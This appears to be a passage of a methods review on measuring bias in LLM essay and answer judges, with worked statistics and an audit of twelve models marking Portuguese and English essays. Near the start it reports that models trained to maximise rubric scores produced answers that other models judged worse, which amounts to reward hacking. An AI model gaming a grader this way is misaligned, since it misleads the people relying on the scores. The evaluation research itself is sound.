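*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to testing this by subject. Its researchers made the same two kinds of addition to a model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four areas. One addition was correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for. The other mentioned an item from the rubric by name without discussing it. The table shows the approximate change in a rubric score out of 100:

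| Area | Unrequested material | Naming an item |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +22.7 | +7.3 |
| Dialogue | +17.9 | +2.3 |
| Writing | +18.9 | no detectable change |
| Science | +10.8 | no detectable change |

These edits add content, so they don't isolate style, but they show that the same kind of addition can earn twice as many points in medicine as in science. The science criteria often require a derivation, so naming a concept isn't enough. The same unrequested material lowered a separate score for avoiding redundancy by 25 to 38 points in all four areas.

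None of these experiments found that changing only an answer's style reliably raised grades in one subject and lowered them in another. The nearest result comes from the same study, which trained models to maximise their rubric scores. When GPT-5.6-luna then compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers in 94% of medical cases, 90% of science cases and 1% of writing cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a similar result for writing but preferred the untrained model's answers in only 1% of science cases. The training changed the answers' content as well as their length, so style alone can't explain these reversals. The studies also don't report the effect of formatting, such as headings and bullet points, separately by subject.

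### How length can create a false subject gap

A judge can create a gap between subjects even if it treats length in exactly the same way in both. Suppose that history and physics answers are equally good, but history answers are longer, and the judge adds two marks for every 100 words. The numbers are invented:

| | History | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 60 | 60 |
| Average length | 600 words | 200 words |
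| Marks added for length | 12 | 4 |
| Average grade | 72 | 64 |

The eight-mark gap comes entirely from the difference in length. A gap of this kind equals the marks per word multiplied by the difference in average length. If the judge instead took off two marks per 100 words, history would average 48 and physics 56.

Adding 100 empty words to every answer would raise both subjects' averages by two marks. A researcher who only compared those two effects would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that length had not contributed to the gap. The researcher has to measure the effect within each subject and then combine it with the length of the answers that students actually write.

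## Statistical methods for separating the judge from the answers

### What the scores can identify

The gap between one judge's average marks in two subjects reflects both the difference in the quality of the answers and any difference in how severely the judge marks each subject. The scores alone are not enough to separate the two, and marking more answers only makes the estimate of the total gap more precise.

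More judges help only partly. Suppose three judges mark the same answers, and their averages are 6, 10 and 14 marks higher in history than in physics. Leaving aside noise, the gap for judge $j$ is

$$G_j = \Delta Q + \Delta S_j$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the real difference in quality and $\Delta S_j$ is how much more lenient the judge is on history than on physics. All three judges read the same answers, so $\Delta Q$ is the same for each of them, and their leniency towards history must differ by up to eight marks. But a real gap of 10 with judge effects of −4, 0 and 4 fits the scores exactly as well as no real gap with effects of 6, 10 and 14.

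The average of the three gaps is 10. If the judges are a random sample from a population whose effects average zero, the 95% interval for the real gap runs from about 0 to 20. Its width reflects only the differences between judges. If every judge in the population is eight marks too lenient on history, the interval is centred eight marks too high but is no wider, because the three gaps are no further apart.

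Judges can easily share a bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that language models and a cheaper kind of judge both tended to score below the human raters and made correlated errors. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking annotations by people and models, lists shared training data, prompts and criteria as possible causes of such errors. *CARE* (2026) tries to estimate hidden factors that affect all judges at once, such as a preference for long or formal answers. If only the judges' scores are available, though, such a method needs assumptions about which factor is quality and which is bias.

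Human marks can show whether a score reflects the judge or the answer, at least relative to the human standard. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 judges that shared one bias and corrected them with 100 or 400 human labels. The correction worked even when the judges' preferences were the reverse of the human ones. When the judges were near-copies of one another and also measured something different from the human standard, the error was up to about twice that of a panel of independent judges.

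Another solution is to have the judge grade answers whose quality is already known. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes 210 short science answers, each assembled from a random selection of ten facts on a checklist. Related statements that did not meet the criterion often replaced the missing facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected 0.1% of those present, so it was lenient in absolute terms. Nobody had to mark the answers to find this out. A similar set of history answers could show whether the judge is more lenient in that subject. But assembled answers repeat the same sentences word for word, which makes them easier to check than students' own writing, so the error rates may not apply to real answers.

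### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory uses the differences among several judges, prompts and runs to measure how similar the scores would have been if the researcher had chosen another acceptable prompt, judge or run. Statisticians use a crossed design with several runs of each combination to estimate how much each term of the sum in the first section adds to the variance of the scores.

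Kishore's tutorial works through an example with simulated data, so its numbers illustrate the method and do not describe any real model. Three judges score 120 written requests by learners of English from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the instruction and five runs of each combination, for 7,200 scores in total. Kishore estimates these variances:

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
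|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Severity of the prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Severity of the judges | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Prompts rank the answers differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Judges rank the answers differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| A prompt's severity depends on the judge | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Three-way interaction | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Differences between runs | 0.108 | 6.7% |

When one judge scored the answers five times with the same prompt, agreement across the runs was high, typically .93. But any error caused by the judge or prompt recurred in every run and counted as agreement.

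The generalizability coefficient counts those errors as errors. It divides the variance from answer quality by the sum of that variance and every component that can change the order of the answers. For one judge, one prompt and one run, it is

$$\frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = \frac{1.089}{1.475} = .74$$

Moving the three interactions (0.052, 0.154 and 0.072) into the numerator gives .93, the same figure as in the reruns. The difference between .93 and .74 therefore comes entirely from the choice of judge and prompt.

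If the researcher averages over $n_p$ prompts, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, each source of error shrinks by the number of times the design samples it:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{Q}}{\sigma^2_{Q} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{QP}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{QS}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{QSP}}{n_p n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_p n_j n_r}}$$

Extra runs reduce only the last term. Five runs of one judge and prompt raise the coefficient from .74 to .78, while two prompts on two judges raise it to .88 with one call fewer:

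| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Calls per answer | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |

The last column gives the dependability coefficient, which is the right one for absolute marks, such as pass marks or comparisons between classes that different judges graded. It adds the severity of judges and prompts to the error (0.053 + 0.077 + 0.009 for a single call), which lowers the coefficient from .74 to .67. The generalizability coefficient leaves out severity because severity does not change the ranking, so it is the right one for ranking essays.

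Neither coefficient measures how reliable a gap between subjects is. To measure that, the researcher has to include answers from both subjects and estimate one more component, the variance across judges in how much more leniently they grade one subject than the other. Even then, any bias that all the judges share remains in the estimated difference between the subjects.

The coefficient also depends on which judges the researcher wants to generalize to. If only these three judges will grade the answers, their disagreements about particular answers count as part of what the panel measures. In Kishore's largest design with one run, the coefficient then rises from .93 to .98. The higher figure applies only to this panel's verdicts, and another panel could rank the answers differently.

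Three judges are also very few for estimating how much judges vary. The estimated variance in judges' severity is 0.077, but its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings of the prompt, since wordings are easy to add, and making more cautious claims about judges.

### Why repeated scoring misses the effect of wording

A judge that gives an answer the same score every time looks perfectly reliable in a repeat test, even if its scores are bad. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores, so its reliability coefficient was 1.000.

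*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* then simulates such a judge with three wordings of the instruction and 210 answers. The scores never vary between runs, but each wording raises or lowers all of them by the same amount. The variance due to wording is .177, compared with .996 for the answers, and the dependability of scores from a single wording averages .865. A repeat test would still give 1.000, as would the generalizability coefficient in this simulation, because a uniform shift does not change the answers' ranking.

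Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate in any one study. In the middle 90% of the simulated studies, dependability ranged from .667 to .988, so a researcher could easily conclude either that wording hardly mattered or that it mattered a lot.

Reliability figures also depend on how much the answers differ in quality, sometimes heavily when the statistic is calculated from a single set of verdicts. One such statistic is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. On the assembled science answers, KR-20 was .5223 for Claude Haiku's verdicts and .5231 for the correct verdicts, although Haiku was wrong on 4.72% of items. In simulations with that error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from .01 to .68.

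### Regression tests for irrelevant features

High generalizability doesn't rule out a bias that every judge and prompt has in common. Kishore's simulated judges all reward length, and the method counts the extra marks as quality. To find the bias, Kishore subtracts the average human score $\bar H_a$ from the average judge score $\bar J_a$ for each answer and regresses the difference on the answer's length $L_a$:

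$$\bar J_a - \bar H_a = \alpha + \beta L_a + \varepsilon_a$$

The intercept $\alpha$ measures the judge's overall severity, and $\beta$ measures how much more the judge rewarded length than the human raters did. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.23 points per standard deviation of length (9.5 words), with an interval from 0.15 to 0.32.

None of the other checks revealed this bias. The judges' combined scores had a weighted kappa of .72 with the human raters, above the usual benchmark of .70. Their average score also matched the human average, but Kishore had raised the simulated judges' scores by 0.20 to make it match.

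Subtracting the human scores matters because longer answers may be better. In the simulation, length correlated at .38 with the human scores and .56 with the judges' scores. Only the excess counts as bias when the human scores are the standard. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) likewise argues that researchers should correct judges relative to human preferences rather than in absolute terms.

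Researchers can fit the regression separately in each subject to see how much of a gap between subjects comes from length. If Kishore's slope held in both subjects, history answers that were 19 words longer than physics answers would gain 0.46 points from the extra length on the scale of 0 to 5. Researchers can also test other features in place of length, such as spelling errors or polite phrases, but only those they think to include.

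The test can also give a false alarm. If the judge uses more of the scale than people do, it scores strong answers too high and weak ones too low, and the difference between its scores and theirs then correlates with anything that good answers tend to have. Kishore suggests adding the average human score to the regression. But human scores are noisy, so among answers with the same human score, longer ones may really be slightly better, and a fair judge would then seem to reward length. It is therefore safer to run the regression with and without the human score and check whether the slope appears in both.

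### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory describes how much judges vary as a group. To estimate the severity of each judge and adjust for it, language testers use the many-facet Rasch model. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) gives it in this form, with the letters adapted to answers and judges:

$$\ln\frac{P_{aijk}}{P_{aij(k-1)}} = \theta_a - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

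The left side of the equation is the log-odds that judge $j$ gives answer $a$ a mark of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. On the right side, $\theta_a$ is the answer's quality, $\beta_i$ is the criterion's difficulty, and $\alpha_j$ is the judge's severity. The threshold $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up from $k-1$ to $k$. A higher $\alpha_j$ means lower marks, so $\alpha_j$ has the opposite sign to $S_j$ in the first section. All the terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

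If the right-hand side is 1 for an average judge, the probability of the higher mark is 73% (odds of about 2.7 to 1). For a judge one logit more severe, the right-hand side is 0 and the probability falls to 50%.

The Council of Europe chapter applies the model to 18 trained human raters on a writing test for learners of German. Raters 14 and 10 gave almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48. But they had read different scripts, and after the model adjusted for the quality of those scripts, the raters' averages were 3.15 and 3.94. Rater 14 was therefore much stricter than Rater 10.

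This adjustment works only if shared answers link the judges. If one group of judges marks all the physics answers and another marks all the history answers, the statistical model cannot separate strict judges from weak answers. Having one judge mark both subjects links the groups, but the comparison then assumes that this judge is equally strict in both.

### Adding a judge-by-subject term

To allow a judge's severity to vary by subject, the researcher adds two terms:

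$$\ln\frac{P_{aijk}}{P_{aij(k-1)}} = \theta_a - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \gamma_g - \varphi_{jg} - \tau_k$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the overall effect of subject $g$, and $\varphi_{jg}$ is the extra severity of judge $j$ in that subject. Every answer belongs to one subject, so the qualities $\theta_a$ have to average zero within each subject for $\gamma_g$ to include the whole difference between subjects. The effects $\varphi_{jg}$ have to average zero across judges. The model can detect one judge who is unusually harsh on physics, but it can't distinguish equal harshness by all the judges from worse physics answers. In both cases, $\gamma_{\text{physics}}$ rises and every $\varphi$ stays at zero.

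The same difficulty arises with groups of students. Women scored 0.66 logits higher than men on the German test, and no individual rater was detectably biased by gender. The Council of Europe chapter concludes that the raters as a group were not biased either, because earlier research had also found a small advantage for women in verbal tasks. That conclusion relies on knowing roughly what the real difference should be. Researchers rarely know how a set of physics answers compares in quality with a set of history answers.

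Human ratings can reveal a bias that all the language models share. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate the hatefulness of social media comments using ten questions. More than 11,000 people had already rated comments with the same questions. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated the models' severity, so a bias shared by all nine models shows up as a difference from people. They also tested whether severity depended on which group a comment targeted, which is the counterpart of a judge-by-subject term, and found that the models' sensitivity to the target differed from people's.

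Fitting separate Rasch models to people and to language models doesn't show which raters are stricter, because each fit has its own zero point. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, fits separate models to human and machine ratings of summaries, so a severity of 0.5 in both fits would not mean that the two raters were equally strict.

### Judges that vary too little

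Rasch models fit a language model's scores poorly when those scores hardly vary from run to run. In the example above, the Rasch model predicts that an average judge will give the higher mark 73% of the time and the lower mark 27%. A judge that gives the higher mark every time is too consistent to fit the Rasch model.

Statisticians measure this with a fit statistic. For each score $x$ they take the gap from the expected score $e$, square it, and divide by the variance $w$ that the model predicts:

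$$z^2 = \frac{(x-e)^2}{w}$$

The average squared standardized residual should be about 1, and a common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5. If the predicted probability of the higher mark is 0.73, a judge that always gives that mark has a value of $(1-0.73)^2/(0.73 \times 0.27)$, or 0.37. Infit, the usual version of this average, weights each squared standardized residual by the predicted variance of the score. Low values can come from a deterministic judge, from halo effects or from a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale.

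*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found low infit values when a language model answered a survey as different people, a task that involves no judging. On a scale calibrated with human answers, 12 of 14 questions had values between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for people. When the researchers calibrated the scale with the model's answers, the low values disappeared and the questions' difficulties spread further apart.

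The Rasch model measures differences relative to the random variation in scores. If a judge almost always scores one answer above another, the estimated distance between them is large even if the scores differ only slightly. One logit can therefore represent a smaller difference in quality when the judges are language models than when they are people, so it is safer to convert the results back into marks. Entering five identical runs as five independent scores makes the standard errors too small.

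High agreement doesn't prove that judges use the scale properly. On a question about violence, the nine models in the study by Sachdeva and Boudol agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was .758), but the thresholds between the five ratings were out of order, which means that at least one of the middle ratings was never the most likely one for any comment.

### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge gives only a pass or a fail, two error rates describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of answers deserving a pass that the judge passes, and specificity is the share deserving a fail that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge reports

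$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sens} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{spec})$$

The first part is the correct passes and the second is the wrong ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges.

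Take an invented case in which 60% of answers deserve to pass in both subjects. Specificity is .90 in both, but sensitivity is .95 in history and .75 in physics:

| | History | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | .60 × .95 = .57 | .60 × .75 = .45 |
| Wrong passes | .40 × .10 = .04 | .40 × .10 = .04 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 61% | 49% |
| Corrected pass rate | (.61 − .10) / .85 = 60% | (.49 − .10) / .65 = 60% |

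The 12-point gap comes entirely from the judge. It equals the true pass rate multiplied by the difference in sensitivity, so it would be larger among stronger students. At a true pass rate of 90%, the gap would be 18 points.

The correction has to use each subject's own error rates. If the average sensitivity of .85 were used for both subjects, the corrected rates would be 68% for history and 52% for physics. The false gap would grow from 12 points to 16, and it would look more trustworthy because the rates had been corrected.

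### Error rates in four real subjects

Error rates do vary this much between subjects in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The judge read a model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the pass rate it would report if 60% of answers were correct in every subject:

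| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported pass rate if 60% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | .919 | .752 | 65% |
| Biology | .975 | .553 | 76% |
| Law | .850 | .637 | 66% |
| Engineering | .512 | .915 | 34% |

The judge would score biology 42 points above engineering even if there were no real difference between them. But some of the low sensitivity in engineering may not come from judge error. An answer counted as correct if its final letter was right, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. If a model reached the right option through poor reasoning, a judge that rejected the answer for that reasoning would look too strict.

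A judge's error rates can also vary within a subject, depending on which model wrote the answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of another judge, Mistral Large, placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the error rates for Qwen's answers, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33 points. Using error rates from another subject carries the same risk.

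The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so it magnifies errors when that number is small. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.1, dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the reported pass rate by ten. Too few human labels can also make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one catalogue of films came from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

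Researchers therefore have to include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the pass rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same point. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. To calculate intervals, the researchers redrew these counts and the papers under review at random 10,000 times, repeating the correction each time. They assumed that the error rates, measured on pairs involving AI reviews, would hold for pairs of human reviews, but acknowledge that they didn't test this.

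### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average error directly, so it needs no sensitivity or specificity and also works for marks out of 100. The judge scores every answer, and people mark a random sample. The estimate is the judge's average over all the answers minus its average error in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_{\text{all}} - \big(\bar J_{\text{sample}} - \bar H_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

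Suppose the judge's marks average 58 in history and 48 in physics, and in samples also marked by humans, the judge is on average 1 mark lower than the humans in history and 7 lower in physics. The corrected averages are 59 and 55, so the gap is 4 marks instead of 10. If the difference between judge and human marks has a standard deviation of 8 and each subject's sample has 50 answers, the 95% interval for the gap is about 4 ± 3, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers.

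A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human average and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\big(\bar J_{\text{rest}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

The judge's average over the remaining answers shows whether the sample happened to be easier or harder than usual. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the human average alone. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and barely affects the estimate.

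Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction and prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues show what this means for the invented pass rates of 61% and 49%. Suppose people mark 100 answers per subject and the judge marks another 1,000:

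| Method | Approximate 95% margin for the gap between subjects |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±13.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±14.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±10.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±9.5 points |

The researcher would get a slightly better estimate by averaging the 200 human marks than by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's grades. The correction uses the human marks only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues show that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about .85 before the correction can beat human marks alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbots, was accurate enough.

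Even PPI++ needs many human marks to measure a small gap. With 400 human marks per subject instead of 100, its margin of error would still be about five points.

### Which answers people should mark

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-marked answers to be a random sample of the answers being graded. Suppose the researcher corrects the physics results with marks from an earlier class in which only 40% deserved to pass. The judge would have passed 36% of that class, which is 4 points too low, so the correction would add 4 points to the physics pass rate and give 53% instead of the true 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 60%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

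That advantage depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same across classes. They may not, because a weaker class probably has more answers that only just deserve to pass, which a judge is most likely to get wrong. Fiedler's biology results show how much error rates can change when the answers come from a different source. A new random sample from each subject avoids the problem with either method.

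Having people review only the answers on which judges disagree can also bias the estimate, because those answers are not typical. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes earlier results do not affect which answers are sampled, although newer versions let researchers choose answers as they go.

PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparisons, but it was not always accurate. In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was 0.3 points. The gap was about four points in the raw verdicts and less than one point with PPI++. In biology, the true gap was 4.8 points. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. All four estimates used human-style labels from the same third of the questions, so one unrepresentative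 sample could have distorted them all. Sunkavalli has applied generalizability theory and the Rasch model to real essays and used human-marked essays to correct for judges' severity.

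## Studies in which many judges mark the same essays

In Sunkavalli's audit, 12 judges marked the same essays three times each, so differences between their average marks can't come from differences between the essays. The audit covers 2,377 student essays, of which 977 are practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 are American school essays from ASAP, a collection released for a scoring competition in 2012.

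The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model. All gave their marks without writing any reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4 marked only the Portuguese essays, because its provider cut off access partway through the study. The calls cost about $460 in total.

### Severity among 12 judges

An ENEM essay gets up to 200 marks for each of five competencies, for a total out of 1,000. The table shows six of the 12 judges on the Portuguese essays:

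| Judge | Average difference from the human mark | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge, gave the average essay 219 fewer marks (interval 212 to 226) than Llama 3.3, the most lenient. That is about 44 marks per competency, more than one 40-mark step on the official scale. But all 12 correlations were between .47 and .56, and Sonnet ranked the essays slightly more like the human markers than Llama did.

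The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no information about the marker. If those markers were lenient, the judges would look more severe than they are. The 219-mark spread among the judges doesn't depend on the human marks.

ASAP has a better human standard, since two trained raters marked each essay. Their averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range on the four essay tasks, while the gap between the highest and lowest judges' averages was 15% to 33%. All 11 judges marked more harshly than the raters on every task. The gap between the extremes of 11 judges will usually be wider than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was 8 to 15 times the raters'.

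That ratio is very imprecise because its estimate of the variation among raters comes from a single pair per task. If several people shared each of the two rater roles, the ratio would also understate how much individuals differ, because differences in how severely they mark would partly average out.

### Sources of variance

For the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the total marks:

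| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judges' severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Severity that depends on the topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges rank the essays differently | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Differences between runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The fourth row is the closest to a judge-by-subject interaction. Its standard deviation is about 16 marks, compared with 64 for overall severity, so a judge that was strict on one topic was about as strict on the others. But all eight topics came from the same exam and used the same rubric, and physics and history differ much more than these topics do.

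Judges mostly gave similar marks when a request was repeated. On a measure that counts only differences between runs as error, nine of the 12 judges reached .80 with one run and the other three with two. If any of the 12 might have given the mark, the table implies that a single mark has a dependability of only about .60. The sampling temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, so repeatability partly depended on that setting.

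Averaging three runs did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained rater. The best judge's typical error was smaller than the gap between the two ASAP raters on one task and larger on the other three.

### Rewording the rubric in two languages

Sunkavalli had 11 judges mark some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric. In Portuguese, the order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was .89). In English, τ was only .56. These figures mean that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

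Judges gave each essay five marks under the Portuguese rubric and a single overall mark under the English one. The students, writing tasks, scales and paraphrases also differed. Any of these could explain the difference in results, so it doesn't show that judges are less stable in English.

The judges were also closer in severity in English, so small changes can reorder them more easily. On the first ASAP task, excluding the most lenient and the most severe judge, the remaining nine differed by at most 7% of the score range. The corresponding figure in Portuguese was 12.5%.

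Another test changed only the rubric format. The judges gave 125 of the Portuguese essays a single overall mark instead of five. This changed their severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the judge. Moving from the Portuguese essays to the English ones changed it by −0.84 to +0.42. Rubric format can therefore change a judge's severity about as much as a change of language, task and students together, and a correction measured with one rubric may be wrong for another.

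### Predictions that failed

Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the main data, although no outside body recorded the date.

| Pre-registered hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges differ substantially in severity | supported |
| One or two runs are enough for a repeatable mark | supported |
| Judges are as accurate as a second trained rater | not supported |
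| Correcting for severity changes the ranking of judges | no detectable change |
| New versions change severity but not agreement with people | refuted, because agreement changed too |
| Judges show more halo than trained raters | narrowly supported, then reversed by a later check |

The essay-marking remedies described below, the evidence on score compression and the comparison of severity across the two collections were exploratory.

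To test the fourth hypothesis, Sunkavalli ranked the judges by weighted kappa. He then estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and removed it from the marks on the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges changed order, but the largest reversal was .029, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to .107. The test was weak because the judges' kappas only ranged from .18 to .38, and it could have missed a reversal half as large as that range.

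### Changes of version

The audit includes five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes in average marks were larger than chance would explain:

| Change of model | Change in average mark | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .32 to .36 | .51 to .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .36 to .25 | .51 to .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .36 to .35 | .55 to .56 |
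| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .18 to .33 | .47 to .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .38 to .38 | .50 to .53 |

Sunkavalli predicted that agreement would stay the same while severity changed, so the usual checks would miss the change. Kappa changed detectably in four of the five cases, which refutes the prediction for kappa. Correlation did not fall in any of them. A school that tracked only correlation would have seen a slight improvement when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, even though students' marks fell by an average of 133.

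The changes also differed in direction, even among judges from the same company. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes in the software that served them may have contributed to the differences.

### Halo and the choice of comparison

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model and correlated its residuals between criteria. The average correlation was .264 for the judges and .148 for the trained raters. The difference of .116 just exceeded the margin of .10 set in advance.

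But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays marked on five criteria, and the raters' came from English essays marked on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges mark the English essays on the raters' criteria and fitted one statistical model to everyone's marks. On one task, the median for judges was then .19 and the raters' figures were .36 and .47. On the other, the median for judges was .37 and the raters' figures were .53 and .59.

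The raters' halo had been no higher than .26 when the model contained only their own marks. It probably rose because the 11 judges outnumber the two human raters in the joint model, so the judges largely determine the estimated quality of each essay. If a rater likes an essay more than the judges do, all of that rater's marks for it are higher than expected, which looks like halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the human raters. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, and there is no good evidence that these judges show more halo than trained raters.

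Changing the harness did reduce halo. When six cheaper judges marked each competency of 125 Portuguese essays in a separate call, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, falling for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli does not report whether these marks were also closer to human marks.

### Score compression and regression to the mean

The judges seemed to compress the marks heavily. On average, they gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge.

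This happens because the essays were sorted into fifths by their human marks, which contain errors. The bottom fifth includes some better essays that got unluckily low marks. If the human marks have a reliability of .6, essays marked 200 below the average are, on average, only 120 below it in quality. A perfect judge would give these essays an average of 80 marks more than the human did, and would give essays marked 200 above the average 80 fewer. This effect is called regression to the mean.

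For a fairer test, Sunkavalli sorted the ASAP essays by the first rater's mark and compared the judges' marks with those of the second rater, whose errors had not affected the sorting. All 11 judges still compressed the marks on two of the four tasks. The judges did not compress them on the third task, and on the fourth, which had long narrative essays, they tended to spread the marks too widely.

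Where compression is real, adding the same number of marks to every essay can't remove it. Weak essays would end up with too many marks and strong ones with too few.

### Calibration with human-marked essays

Sunkavalli tested how well an anchor set, a group of essays with human marks, can correct a judge. The simplest correction adds the judge's average shortfall on the anchor essays to all of its other marks. These are the typical errors (RMSE) on 400 different Portuguese essays, averaged over the judges:

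| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error in marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant added to every mark | 10 | 167 |
| Constant added to every mark | 30 | 162 |
| Constant added to every mark | 100 | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment | 100 | 154 |

An adjustment that matched the whole distribution of marks did worse, with an error of 178, because 100 essays are too few to estimate it well. The difference between the constant and the straight line was too small to tell which was better.

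Ten essays seem almost as good as 100, but that is true only for individual marks. After a perfect constant correction, a judge's errors would still have a standard deviation of about 160. The estimated constant has a standard error of about 160 divided by the square root of the number of anchors, which is 51 marks for ten essays and 16 for 100. Combining the two for ten essays gives

$$\sqrt{160^2 + 51^2} \approx 168$$

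which is close to the measured 167. For a single essay, the extra 51 hardly matters. But every essay gets the same constant, so the average mark of a whole class can be wrong by the full amount. Its 95% margin is about ±100 marks with ten anchors and ±31 with 100. A comparison between classes or subjects therefore needs many more anchor essays than the typical error suggests.

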